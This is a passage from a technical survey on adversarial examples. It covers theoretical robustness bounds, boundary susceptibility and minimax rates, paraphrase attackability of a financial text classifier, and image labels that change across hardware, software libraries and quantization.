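The guarantee also depends heavily on U. If a class is spread evenly over images whose pixels all have values between 0 and 0.5, its density is 2^3072, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 18. That is larger than the typical distance between two random images from the class, which is about 11.

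Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make a different assumption. They suppose that a generator turns d independent standard normal numbers into an image, and that changing those numbers by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. If the classifier gives no label to more than half of the images, the probability that a change of size η can alter an image's label is at least

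1 − √(π/2) e^(−(η/L)²/2).

A change of 2L is enough for at least 83 percent of images. Whether this change is small relative to the image depends on the generator. When L is 1, the change is 20 percent of a typical image's length if d is 100 and that length is 10. It is 2 percent if d is 10,000 and the length is 100.

### Do real images fit the assumptions?

Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. Gilmer and colleagues tested how much this matters using handwritten digits from MNIST. They made an artificial set of errors by cutting off 1 percent of the digits along the direction in which digits vary most. The average distance from a digit to the nearest error in this set was 6.59. A convolutional network they trained was wrong on 0.7 percent of digits, but the average distance to its nearest error was only 1.3. An adversarially trained network was wrong on 1.4 percent,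 twice as many, but the average distance to its nearest error was an estimated 5.0, almost four times as far.

Therefore, no theorem based only on the error rate can explain why the ordinary network's errors were so close to typical inputs. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) used a method for estimating from samples how spread out a real dataset is, and similarly found that this geometry is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

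Fawzi and colleagues also found a wide gap between their theoretical limit on robustness and the robustness they measured. They trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. Their theorem then implied that, for a quarter of the images, a change of at most 10 percent of the image's length could alter any classifier's label. In their measurements, a change of about 0.02 percent was enough for two ordinary networks, and 0.2 percent was enough for an adversarially trained one. The theorem therefore rules out very little, and most of these networks' vulnerability must have another cause.

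Later work has focused on data concentrated in small parts of the input space. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that this concentration determines whether a robust classifier exists. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) gives an example with two classes so concentrated that the guarantee from Shafahi and colleagues for attacks on a limited number of pixels falls below zero. But *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that concentration is not enough for robustness, because the small regions that hold different classes could still be close together.

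Adding noise to real images avoids part of this problem, because noisy copies of a photograph follow a normal distribution if the noise does. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this to apply the isoperimetric inequality to real networks in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel value causes errors on 1 percent of copies, at least half of the copies are within 0.233 of an error. The noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5, more than 20 times as far.

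The inequality applies to the noisy copies but not to the original photograph. For each original, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which 1 percent of copies were misclassified and compared it with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images were close to the line that a flat boundary would give. The adversarially trained network deviated most from that line, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

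The match was sometimes poor for individual images. For a picture of a panda, a flat boundary would put the class "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found it at 0.189. Another attack reached a different wrong class, "indri", at 0.024. A random test can measure how common one kind of error is and still miss a rarer kind that is much closer.

### Data on a low-dimensional surface

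The errors on the concentric spheres lie on the same surface as the data, but errors may also lie just off that surface, where no natural input falls. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that the important quantity is the codimension, the dimension of the input space minus the dimension of the data surface.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, but only the first ever varies and the other 99 are always 0. The correct label is A if the first pixel is positive and B if it is negative. A classifier that uses the sign of the sum of all 100 pixels labels every natural image correctly, because the other 99 add nothing. But an image whose first pixel is 1 is only 1/√100 = 0.1 from this classifier's boundary, because an attacker can change every pixel slightly. If the classifier ignored the unused pixels, the distance would be 1. Training on natural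 images doesn't favor either linear classifier, and adding more unused pixels would bring the first one's boundary even closer.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this with two circles, of radius 1 and 3, in a space with more and more unused dimensions. They used 1,000 training points per circle, which covered the circles densely. On average, the networks became steadily easier to attack as the number of unused dimensions grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, labelled almost all of the resulting adversarial examples correctly.

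With a codimension of 1, where the only direction off the circle was the radial one in its own plane, 88 percent of the attacks' changes were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the data, compared with about 11 percent of random directions. With a codimension of 500 the share was 93 percent, but almost every random direction is that close to perpendicular in that case, so this figure is little evidence that the attacks tend to leave the surface.

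Adversarial training did not fully solve the problem on a second dataset of two parallel planes. It protects small balls around the training points, and these balls fill a smaller share of the space near the data as the codimension grows. Attacks smaller than the training radius still succeeded, and the change they needed shrank as the number of dimensions grew.

For low-dimensional data, the theorems therefore no longer imply that every classifier has nearby errors, but this doesn't make networks safe, because training can still leave the boundary close to the data. Shafahi and colleagues note that their argument can still apply if one first adds a little noise to the images, which gives the surface some thickness.

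### Different vulnerability in the same number of dimensions

To separate the effects of dimension and image content, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They prove that doubling an image's width and height exactly doubles the ℓ2 change needed to fool every possible classifier. Since the image's ℓ2 norm also doubles, the larger digits are not inherently easier to attack. Ordinary networks were still much more vulnerable on the larger digits, but the change needed to fool adversarially trained networks doubled as predicted. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, were far more vulnerable than classifiers for digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels, with or without adversarial training.

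In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) studied the shape of the boundary. They measured an image's 0.7-persistence, the largest standard deviation of normally distributed noise up to which at least 70 percent of noisy copies keep the image's label. For a flat boundary, this is about 1.9 times the image's distance to the boundary in any number of dimensions, so a different ratio indicates that the boundary is curved.

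The table shows some of their results for MNIST. The change is the ℓ2 size of the attack divided by √784, or 28.

| Network | Test accuracy | Average change | Persistence, natural images | Persistence, adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, strong regularisation | 86.9% | 0.278 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| One layer, weak regularisation | 92.1% | 0.123 | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 97.6% | 0.087 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
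| Convolutional, 512 channels | 99.2% | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.09 |

All four networks take 784-pixel inputs, but the size of the change needed to cause an error differs among them by a factor of three. The least accurate network required the largest change, so neither the number of dimensions nor the ordinary error rate predicts how large the change must be here.

For the network VGG-16, the persistence of ImageNet goldfinch pictures averaged 0.0146, compared with 0.0011 for their adversarial versions. Part of this difference is expected, because adversarial images often lie just past the boundary. However, along the path from one goldfinch picture to its adversarial version, persistence dropped sharply around the boundary crossing. With a flat boundary, it would shrink to zero on the way to the boundary and grow again at the same rate beyond it. The sharp drop therefore suggests that the original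 class surrounds a narrow adversarial region. This fits the finding by Paiton and colleagues that ordinary networks' boundaries mostly bend away from natural images.

Bell and colleagues also measured the angles at which straight lines between images cross the boundary. Lines from natural to adversarial images crossed it at closer to a right angle than lines between two natural images did. They conclude that dimension is not the only cause of the vulnerability. The angles alone only weakly support this, because the measurement did not vary the dimension. The differences between networks with identical inputs are more direct evidence.

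## The probability that an input can be pushed across the boundary

Since the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine a network's risk under attack, one also needs to know how much of the data lies near that network's own boundary. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, call this amount the boundary susceptibility probability and prove how it relates to the error rate under attack. For a classifier f and an attack radius r, it is

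B_r(f) = P(some x′ within r of X has f(x′) ≠ f(X)),

where X is a random input from the data. An input is susceptible if it has such an x′ nearby. The definition doesn't mention true labels, so researchers can estimate B_r from unlabelled inputs, with the same attacks and verifiers that they use to measure boundary distances.

### Boundary error counts only correct predictions

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) had earlier defined the boundary error, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, as the probability that an input is both susceptible and correctly classified. Adding the boundary error to the ordinary error rate gives exactly the error rate under attack, because an attacker can add errors only on inputs that the classifier gets right.

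In the earlier example of a network that is right on 90 percent of images, B_r was 6.3 percent, and 3.7 percent of the correctly classified images were within r of the boundary. The boundary error is therefore 0.9 × 3.7, or 3.3 percent, and the error rate under attack is 13.3 percent. The other 3 percentage points of B_r are misclassified images, and an attacker who pushes one of them across the boundary may correct the mistake.

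The boundary error gives the exact effect of an attack but requires the true labels. B_r depends only on where the inputs fall and where the classifier changes its label, so it is easier to bound using geometry, but it determines the effect of an attack only to within a factor of two.

### Between half the sum and the whole

Even the best classifier makes mistakes if identical inputs can have different true labels. Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1, and let η(x) be the chance that an input x has label 1. The Bayes classifier answers 1 when η(x) is at least ½, which gives the lowest possible error rate. The ordinary excess risk E₀(f) is f's error rate minus that minimum. The adversarial excess risk E_r(f) is f's error rate under attack minus the same minimum. For every classifier and every distribution of the data, Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that

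½(E₀(f) + B_r(f)) ≤ E_r(f) ≤ E₀(f) + B_r(f).

The proof handles each input x separately. Let Δ be the distance between η(x) and ½, so the Bayes classifier is wrong on x with probability ½ − Δ. If x is not susceptible, an attacker can't change the prediction, and x adds the same amount to both kinds of excess risk. That amount is 0 if f agrees with the Bayes classifier and 2Δ if it doesn't.

If x is susceptible, an attacker who knows the true label can always make the classifier output the other label. The classifier is then wrong with probability 1, so x adds 1 − (½ − Δ) = ½ + Δ to the adversarial excess. x also adds 1 to B_r and either 0 or 2Δ to the ordinary excess, and these two contributions sum to 1 or 1 + 2Δ. Since Δ is at most ½, the adversarial contribution of ½ + Δ is at least half of either sum and no larger than either. Averaging over all inputs gives the theorem.

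For a classifier that agrees with the Bayes classifier, the adversarial excess is close to B_r if the labels near the boundary are almost certain, and close to B_r/2 if the two labels are almost equally likely there.

### One boundary and ten boundaries

Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, let η(x) = x, and let the classifier answer 1 when x is at least 0.5. This is the Bayes classifier, so its ordinary excess error is zero. Its error rate is 25 percent, because many inputs have uncertain labels.

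The susceptible inputs are those between 0.5 − r and 0.5 + r, so B_r = 2r. Each input x in this interval adds ½ + |x − ½| to the adversarial excess, and integrating over the interval gives r + r². At r = 0.01, B_r is 0.02 and the adversarial excess is 0.0101, just above the lower limit of 0.01. The boundary error is also 0.0101, and the remaining 0.0099 of B_r comes from inputs that are misclassified without any attack.

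Moving the threshold to 0.6 leaves B_r at 0.02 but adds an ordinary excess of 0.01. The adversarial excess rises to 0.0201, between the limits of 0.015 and 0.03. If the true label instead changed abruptly from 0 to 1 at 0.5, the original classifier would have an adversarial excess of 0.02, which equals the upper limit in that case.

A classifier whose label changes at ten well-separated points has ten susceptible intervals, so B_r is 0.2 at the same radius. Its adversarial excess is therefore at least 0.1, whatever the true labels are. Such boundaries can have almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. If a classifier gives the wrong label on ten separate intervals, each one millionth wide, they add at most 0.00001 to its error rate but about 0.2 to B_r.

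In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the true label alternates between 0 and 1 on strips of width r, so every input is close enough to a boundary to be susceptible. The Bayes classifier is always right without an attack but always wrong under attack. A classifier that always outputs 1 is wrong half the time in both cases, which is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve under attack.

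### How common ambiguous inputs are

To say how large the adversarial cost can be, one needs to limit how many boundaries the data can justify. Zhang, Peng and Yang use the margin condition

P(|η(X) − ½| ≤ t) ≤ Ctᵅ for every t > 0.

In words, inputs whose label probability is close to ½ are rare, and they become rarer at a minimum rate as the allowed distance from ½ shrinks. A larger α means a faster minimum rate. With η(x) = x and uniform inputs, the probability that η(x) is within t of ½ is 2t, so α is 1. If η crosses ½ at the same point but is flat there, with |η(x) − ½| = (x − ½)², the probability is 2√t and α is ½. One input in five then has a label probability within 0.01 of ½, compared with one in fifty when η(x) = x.

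The margin condition limits how many inputs are ambiguous but not where they are. A second assumption, smoothness, limits how fast η can change. For a smoothness β of at most 1, moving a distance s changes η by at most a constant times s^β. When β is 1, the slope of η is bounded, and when β is ½, η can rise as steeply as a square root does at zero. Values above 1 also limit how fast the slope can change.

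Together, the two conditions limit B_r for the Bayes classifier. For β up to 1, any input within r of a point where η is ½ has η within a constant times r^β of ½. The margin condition then limits the share of such inputs to a constant times r^(αβ). For α = ½ and β = 1, the limit is a constant times the square root of r. A classifier without some of these boundaries can do better under attack than the Bayes classifier.

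### How the cost grows with the radius

Zhang, Peng and Yang derive the minimax rate, which describes how the lowest adversarial excess that any learning method can guarantee depends on r and the number of training examples n. The guarantee has to hold for every distribution that satisfies their conditions. These include a density that is neither zero nor unbounded anywhere in the unit cube. With d input coordinates, the rate is

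n^(−β̄(1+α)/(2β̄+d)) + ψ(r).

The first term is the error from learning with limited data, and it disappears as n grows. Here β̄ is the harmonic mean of the smoothness values in the d coordinate directions. The second term is the error from the attack, which in the worst case remains even if the distribution is known exactly. It depends on α and on β₋, the smoothness in the least smooth direction. The table gives examples at r = 0.0001, with all constant factors set to 1.

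| α | β₋ | ψ(r) | Value at r = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | ½ | r^0.5 | 0.01 |
| ½ | 1 | r^0.75 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | r | 0.0001 |
| ½ | 2 | r log(e/r) | 0.001 |

In general, the cost grows as r^(β₋(1+α)/(β₋+1)) when αβ₋ is below 1. It is proportional to r, as it is for a single ordinary boundary, when αβ₋ is above 1, or when αβ₋ equals 1 and β₋ is at most 1. If αβ₋ equals 1 and β₋ is above 1, the cost grows as r log(1/r), because η can cross ½ at ever smaller scales near a single point. Each scale adds about r to the cost, and the number of scales that matter is proportional to log(1/r).

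### Why the least smooth direction governs the cost

Suppose that along one coordinate there is a stretch of length h where η is above ½ in one part and below it in another, by about h^β in each. A classifier can remove the boundary by giving the whole stretch one label, but it is then wrong on a part whose length is proportional to h, which adds about h × h^β = h^(β+1) to its ordinary loss. If it keeps both labels, a length of about r becomes susceptible. The stretch therefore adds at least about the smaller of h^(β+1) and r to the total loss, and the two are equal when h = r^(1/(β+1)).

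The margin condition limits the number of such stretches. M stretches have total length Mh, and η can be within about h^β of ½ along all of it, so Mh can be at most about h^(αβ). The total, M times r, then comes to r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)), the rate above.

For r = 0.0001, α = ½ and β = 1, the critical length is 0.01. There can be about 10 such stretches, which together add 0.001 to the probability that an input can be pushed across the boundary. If β is ½, the critical length falls to about 0.002, and there can be about 100 stretches, which add 0.01. A smaller β allows a rougher η, which can cross ½ and move well away from it over a shorter distance, so more boundaries worth keeping fit in the same space.

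Smoothness in the other directions can't prevent this, because η might vary only along its roughest coordinate, and the attacker can move along it. Smoothness in those directions does help learning from data, because an estimate can average over a long distance in a smooth direction to make up for a short one in a rough direction. For example, with α = ½ and two coordinates of smoothness ½ and 2, raising the 2 to 10 improves the learning term from n^(−0.33) to n^(−0.37), while the attack term stays at r^0.5.

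### Accuracy against robustness

A classifier that has to be almost as accurate as the Bayes classifier can't remove many boundaries. Zhang, Peng and Yang calculate how this affects the adversarial excess when β₋ is at most 1 and αβ₋ is below 1. With r = 0.0001, α = ½ and β₋ = 1 again, plenty of data, and all constants set to 1, the adversarial excess can be as high as 0.01 if the ordinary excess may be at most one in a million. Allowing an ordinary excess of one in a thousand lowers that maximum to 0.001, and allowing more doesn't improve the rate further.

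The conflict is milder with less data, because the classifier can't find the smallest boundaries anyway. With one input coordinate, a million examples and r = 0.001, the same formulas give an adversarial excess of 0.010 for a classifier that learns at the best ordinary rate, compared with 0.0056 for one that is allowed to be less accurate.

A simulation with 400 examples compared two ways to choose how finely a classifier divides the input space, one based on its ordinary error on held-out data and the other on its error under attack. As r grew, B_r rose sharply with the first method and stayed much lower with the second, which raised the ordinary excess only modestly.

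They also tested their method on 569 breast tumours, using three measurements of the cell nuclei in each. Its test error, averaged over attack radii from 0 to 0.08, was 6.4 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for neural networks trained on PGD examples and 7.0 percent for networks trained with TRADES, a method that Zhang and colleagues based on their decomposition. Each case had only three inputs, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would do on images.

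### Learning a classifier with little boundary

Other researchers have studied whether an efficient algorithm can guarantee a small B_r, which they call the boundary volume. Lange and Vasilyan (2025) start with linear classifiers in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*. The probability that a standard normal input lies within distance r of a flat boundary is at most about 0.8r, in any number of dimensions.

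An efficient algorithm for matching the best linear classifier on noisy data returns the sign of a polynomial rather than a linear classifier. Such a classifier can have a boundary that passes close to almost every input. Lange and Vasilyan give the example of the sign of a product of many coordinates, which changes whenever one coordinate crosses zero. With 100 normally distributed coordinates and r = 0.01, about 55 percent of inputs are susceptible, compared with at most 0.8 percent for a linear classifier.

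The algorithm fits the polynomial under constraints on how often random noise changes its output. It then divides the input space into four slabs and assigns labels by applying a separate threshold to the polynomial in each slab. Finally, it corrects isolated labels by checking how the classifier labels noisy copies of each input. For a chosen accuracy ε, the classifier's error exceeds that of the best linear classifier by at most a constant times ε, and B_r is at most a constant times r + ε. These bounds require the inputs to follow a log-concave distribution with thin tails and the same variance in every direction, such as the standard normal.

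Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, extend the guarantee to curved boundaries for normally distributed inputs. Their algorithm returns a classifier that is nearly as accurate as the best one with B_r at most Kr at every radius r, and whose own B_r is at most a constant times Kr. Computing how much a polynomial can vary within a ball is intractable in general, so they add an extra input to the polynomial and require its slope in that input to be at least as steep as its slope in all the others together. The polynomial's values with the extra input raised and lowered by r then bound how much the prediction can vary within distance r.

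K depends on the shape of the boundary as well as on how many pieces it has. It can be proportional to m for an arbitrary combination of m linear classifiers, but is at most about √(log m) for an intersection of m half-spaces. For uniform inputs on a line, one threshold gives K = 2 and ten give K = 20. In the slower regimes found by Zhang, Peng and Yang, no single K works for every r, because the number of boundaries worth keeping grows as r shrinks.

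A small B_r doesn't make a classifier easy to learn from examples. Lange and colleagues consider exponentially many possible inputs that are all far apart and have arbitrary labels. A classifier can be robust around each one, but a learner has to see a large share of the inputs to know their labels.

### Population attackability for text

For text, an attacker rewrites a sentence instead of changing pixel values, so the attack radius needs a different meaning. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, use a second language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and measure how far the paraphrase's list is from the original's. The attacker may only use paraphrases within a distance s of the original.

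They define the attackability margin Z(x) as the classifier's score at x, in absolute value, divided by the most that the score can change per unit of budget. This is the same estimate as dividing the score gap by the slope. Population attackability is then

A(s) = P(Z(X) < s),

the share of texts whose label would change within the budget if the score were linear. Like B_r, it ignores the true label. With n texts, the measured share is within √(ln(40)/2n) of the true one at all budgets at once, with 95 percent confidence. For 185 texts, this is about 10 percentage points.

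They tested the measure on FinBERT, a classifier that labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They used only sentences it classified correctly, so every change of label was an error. When they estimated the slopes from paraphrases, attackability reached about 97 percent at the largest budgets. A search through the paraphrases themselves, typically 35 per sentence, succeeded on at most 39 percent of the sentences.

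Both figures are poor estimates of the true share. The search figure is probably too low, because the search had too few paraphrases in the directions that mattered most and likely missed many that would work. The linear estimate is too high, because the actual score levelled off and every observed change of label needed a larger budget than predicted. The paper also correlates Z with the smallest successful budget over 184 sentences whose label changed. That is nearly all the sentences tested, which is hard to reconcile with the 39 percent. The search counts only changes towards one competing label, which may explain part of the difference.

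Z was better at ranking sentences. Its rank correlation with the smallest successful budget was 0.58. In about 91 percent of pairs at the median budget, the sentence with a successful paraphrase had a lower Z than the sentence without one.

### What the theorems can't predict for image networks

For two-label data, the inequality between adversarial excess and B_r needs no assumptions. If each image's label is certain, the argument also works with more than two classes, because at least one of any two different labels must be wrong. A measured B_r is therefore informative about a network's error rate under attack. For example, Paiton and colleagues tested an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 images and found a boundary point within 0.25 of almost every one, so an attacker with that radius could make the network wrong on almost all of them.

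The minimax rates can't predict such a figure. They assume a density above some minimum everywhere in the unit cube, whereas photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. A smooth η must also pass through ½ somewhere between two classes, and the density condition implies that the data include ambiguous inputs there, but real collections may contain hardly any images between a ship and a frog. Nobody knows the values of α and β for photographs, and η has no clear meaning for pixel patterns that never occur.

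The number of dimensions also makes the learning term useless. With 3,072 pixel values, α = ½ and a smoothness of 1 in every direction, the term is n^(−0.0005), which is 0.995 for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and would still be 0.987 for a trillion images. Lange and Vasilyan's algorithm would also take too long to run. Its running time grows roughly as d^(1/ε²), which for ε = 0.1 and 3,072 inputs is about 10³⁴⁹ steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. Pixel values don't follow a normal distribution either.

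Even if the assumptions held, the rates would describe only the best classifier on the worst distribution, not where gradient training puts the boundary of a particular network. Zhang, Peng and Yang leave open whether boundary susceptibility helps explain why neural networks are more sensitive in some directions than in others. Lange and colleagues write that achieving a small boundary volume for modern large-scale systems "remains far from reach".

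## Images whose label depends on the processor or software library

Processors and software libraries round sums differently, so a trained network's decision boundary is in a slightly different place on each combination of hardware and software, or platform. If an image falls between the boundaries of two platforms, the same network labels it differently on each. Such images are very rare among ordinary photographs, but an attacker who knows the network can often construct one.

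### Why platforms compute different scores

In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran the same trained networks on 75 platforms, 64 using ordinary processors (CPUs) and 11 using graphics processors (GPUs). For a single network and image, the platforms produced up to 26 different lists of class probabilities.

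On CPUs, the main cause was the order of addition. Modern CPUs add several pairs of numbers at once, and newer ones can handle more pairs than older ones, so different generations of processor can add the same numbers in a different order and round the sum differently.

Results from two-core CPUs fell into five groups that closely matched the processor generations. With 16 or more cores, there were only three groups. Dividing the work among many cores leaves each core too little to use its widest instructions, so newer chips add numbers in the same order as older ones. The same type of chip can therefore give different scores depending on how many cores it has.

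On GPUs, the main cause was the choice of algorithm for convolutions, the operations that slide small filters across an image. Several algorithms give the same result in exact arithmetic but round differently. Just before processing the first image, the software times them and picks the fastest for each layer. Small variations in timing can change the choice, so the same GPU may give different results from one session to the next. An Nvidia P100 that processed the same image in 33 separate sessions produced four different results. Each CPU always reproduced its own results exactly.

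The number of different results also depended on numerical precision. One network gave nine different results on 14 CPU configurations in 32-bit arithmetic, four in 64-bit and three in 16-bit. In 16-bit arithmetic, one ULP (the gap between adjacent representable numbers) is 8,192 times as large as in 32-bit, so many small differences disappear, but those that remain are larger.

### How often ordinary images change label

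Schlögl and colleagues report that these differences rarely changed the label of a natural image. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) measured how often labels change when a trained network is prepared for phones or servers with programs called converters. Rane converted four public ImageNet classifiers in many ways and compared the converted networks' labels with those of the originals on 7,854 photographs from 20 classes.

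| Number format after conversion | Labels that changed |
|---|---|
| Full 32-bit precision | None |
| TF32, a faster format with fewer digits | 0.01 to 0.11 percent |
| 16-bit | 0.13 to 0.33 percent |
| 8-bit integers, where accuracy stayed about the same | 2.4 to 4.1 percent |

The first row covers 27 conversions. None changed a label in 7,854 images, so the true rate of label changes for each is probably below 0.04 percent. No logit moved by more than 0.0045, which was too little to change any label in the test. One converter allowed TF32 by default, so a developer who asked for 32-bit arithmetic could get the results in the second row without noticing.

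Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) got a similar result on a much smaller computer. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, they ran a small CIFAR-10 network on a Raspberry Pi with two software backends. The scores differed for all 1,000 test images, but every label stayed the same.

Differences between cameras change a classifier's answers far more often than differences in arithmetic do. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) used five phones to photograph pictures shown on a screen and gave all the photographs to the same classifier. For 14 to 17 percent of the pictures, the classifier was right on at least one phone's photograph and wrong on another's. Converting the same raw camera data with two different programs led to disagreements on 14 percent of images, and saving photographs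 in different file formats led to disagreements on almost 10 percent.

The researchers then ran the classifier on five phones using identical JPEG files, and only 0.64 percent of images gave conflicting results. These conflicts came from differences in how the phones decoded JPEG files, and they disappeared with PNG files, which every phone decoded identically.

### Label changes from quantization

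Quantization replaces a network's weights, and often its intermediate values, with small integers so that the network runs faster and uses less memory. If a layer's values range from −1 to 1, an 8-bit version can represent them only in steps of about 0.008. The resulting errors are much larger than 32-bit rounding errors, which is why the values in the last row of the table are much higher than those in the other rows.

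These changes can have little effect on test accuracy. One 8-bit conversion in Rane's study changed 4.07 percent of a ResNet-50's labels but lowered its accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. It corrected 102 of the original network's mistakes and introduced 114 new ones. The other 100 or so changes replaced one wrong label with another. In a typical case with a different converter, the original network gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12, and the 8-bit version ranked "cocker spaniel" higher.

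The changes also depend on the sample of images that the converter uses to choose each layer's range. Two 8-bit versions of the ResNet-50, made by the same converter from different samples of 256 images, gave different labels to 3.44 percent of photographs. The first version differed from the original network slightly more often.

Most of the labels that change belong to images near the boundary. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, Kiselev (2026) reduced the weights of a CIFAR-10 network to 6 bits. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points, and 5.3 percent of labels changed. Among the fifth of images with the smallest score gaps, 24.5 percent of labels changed, which accounts for about nine in ten of all the changes.

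A small gap is a less reliable sign of a label change when quantization damages the network. In Rane's tests, 8-bit conversion lowered the accuracy of two networks designed for phones by 3 to 84 points, and many images with large gaps changed label too. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) found that quantized networks disagree with the originals more often when the test images differ from the training data, for example because of fog.

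Boundary points are useful for checking a conversion. Rane picked the 200 images with the smallest gaps from a separate pool, using only the original network. At least one of them changed label in each of the 40 conversions that changed 0.5 percent or more of the labels in the main test. In a random set of 200 images, none changed label in two of those 40 conversions.

The label a quantized network gives an image can depend on the integer routine used to run it. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran the same quantized ResNet-50 file on several devices. Two devices that used the same integer routine agreed on all 1,000 test images, but pairs with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965. With the 32-bit version of the network, every pair agreed on all 1,000 images. Computers add integers exactly in any order, so the disagreements arise after the addition, when routines use different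 methods to scale the sum back to 8 bits and round it.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, by contrast, got identical outputs from their quantized networks on every ARM processor they tested, even where the software used different routines. Whether a quantized network gives the same labels everywhere therefore depends on the software that runs it, not only on its use of integers.

Some language models differ more between computers. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), one model changed its answer on 56 of 1,999 questions when the same file ran on a different computer, and another changed its answer on 224. Of these disagreements, 20 were retested and all reappeared, so random variation between runs doesn't explain them. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports a smaller effect for another model. Switching software changed 0.25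 to 0.33 percent of its decisions, while 8-bit quantization changed 0.88 to 2.12 percent.

### Boundary samples

An image that gets different labels on different processors can reveal which processor a service uses. If a network is licensed only for certain hardware, its owner could check that a service complies by submitting such an image and looking at the label. In *iNNformant*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) developed an algorithm that turns ordinary test images into these images, which they call boundary samples.

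The algorithm needs full access to the network. It first approaches the boundary on a local computer with the step

xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ + c · δ · α · sign(∇m(xᵢ₋₁)).

Here ∇m is the network's gradient with respect to the image. The step uses only the sign of each component, so every pixel value changes by the same amount. The factor c is −1 while the label is correct and +1 once it is wrong, so the steps reverse direction each time the image crosses the boundary. The factor δ is the difference in probability between the two highest classes, which makes the steps shorter near the boundary. The constant α sets the overall step length.

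The classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 shows how this works if δ is the score gap and α is 0.2. The point (2, 1) has a score of 5, so each coordinate falls by 1. The new point (1, 0) has a score of −2, which puts it on the other side of the boundary, so each coordinate rises by 0.4. The next two scores are 0.8 and −0.32. Every step crosses the boundary and reduces the gap by 60 percent. If α were 0.3, each step would overshoot by more than the last, and the search would never converge. A very small α would make the search too slow.

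The local search continues until the two probabilities differ by less than about one in a million. The algorithm then classifies the image on every type of processor and groups the processors by label. If they all give the same label, it takes another step towards the nearest boundary. Otherwise, it takes the smallest group and tries to move the image across the boundaries of all but one of the processors in that group. The search succeeds when one processor family gives a label that no other family gives.

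The four processor families were AMD Rome and three groups of Intel processors. Starting from 400 random test images per dataset, the algorithm succeeded for 282 images (70.5 percent) on Fashion-MNIST and 113 (28.25 percent) on CIFAR-10. In one example, a network was 95.6 percent confident that a picture showed a shirt. After the search, two older types of Intel processor labelled the resulting image a coat, while the others still labelled it a shirt, with about 50.0001 percent confidence.

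The changes were hard to see. On Fashion-MNIST, the median change was about 0.8 brightness steps per pixel, so saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit file would alter or erase much of the change. Schlögl and colleagues left open whether boundary samples could survive being saved this way. They found no boundary samples for ImageNet in a reasonable time.

In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025) made similar images with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. Their search changes an image to push each of two versions of a network away from the label the other gives. It always succeeded between different number formats on the same GPU. It usually succeeded between GPUs, but failed for two Nvidia cards with nearly identical designs. The researchers want customers to be able to check which hardware a provider really uses.

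### Chimera examples

In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) looked for images whose label depends on the linear algebra library. Neural network software uses such a library for matrix multiplication, and the library splits large matrices into blocks and adds up the results. The standard for these libraries defines the result but not the order of the steps. They call an image a Chimera example if it is valid, meaning that it has 8-bit pixel values, and every library compared gives it a different label.

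The researchers tested six libraries: OpenBLAS, BLIS, Eigen, Intel MKL, Apple Accelerate and Nvidia cuBLAS. The first four ran on the same Intel processor, so differences in hardware can't explain the conflicts among them. Apple's library needs an Apple computer and Nvidia's needs an Nvidia GPU. They processed one image at a time, because the batch size can also change the order of addition.

For the first 2,000 steps, the search uses a single library to move the image close to the boundary. It then takes up to 3,000 more steps in which each library has a different target label. At each step, it rounds the image to the nearest valid one and stops if the libraries label it differently. Otherwise, it computes a gradient with each library, averages the gradients and applies the result to the unrounded image. Changes too small to affect the rounded image can therefore add up over several steps.

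The different targets drive the image towards the boundary. Suppose both libraries give an image a probability p of being a truck and 1 − p of being a car. With the usual training loss, the gradient from the library whose target is "truck" raises the truck's score relative to the car's by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and the gradient from the other library lowers it by an amount proportional to p. The net change is proportional to 1 − 2p, which is −0.8 at p = 0.9, a strong move towards "car", and zero at p = 0.5. The image therefore settles where the two classes are about equally likely, and rounding may then decide the label.

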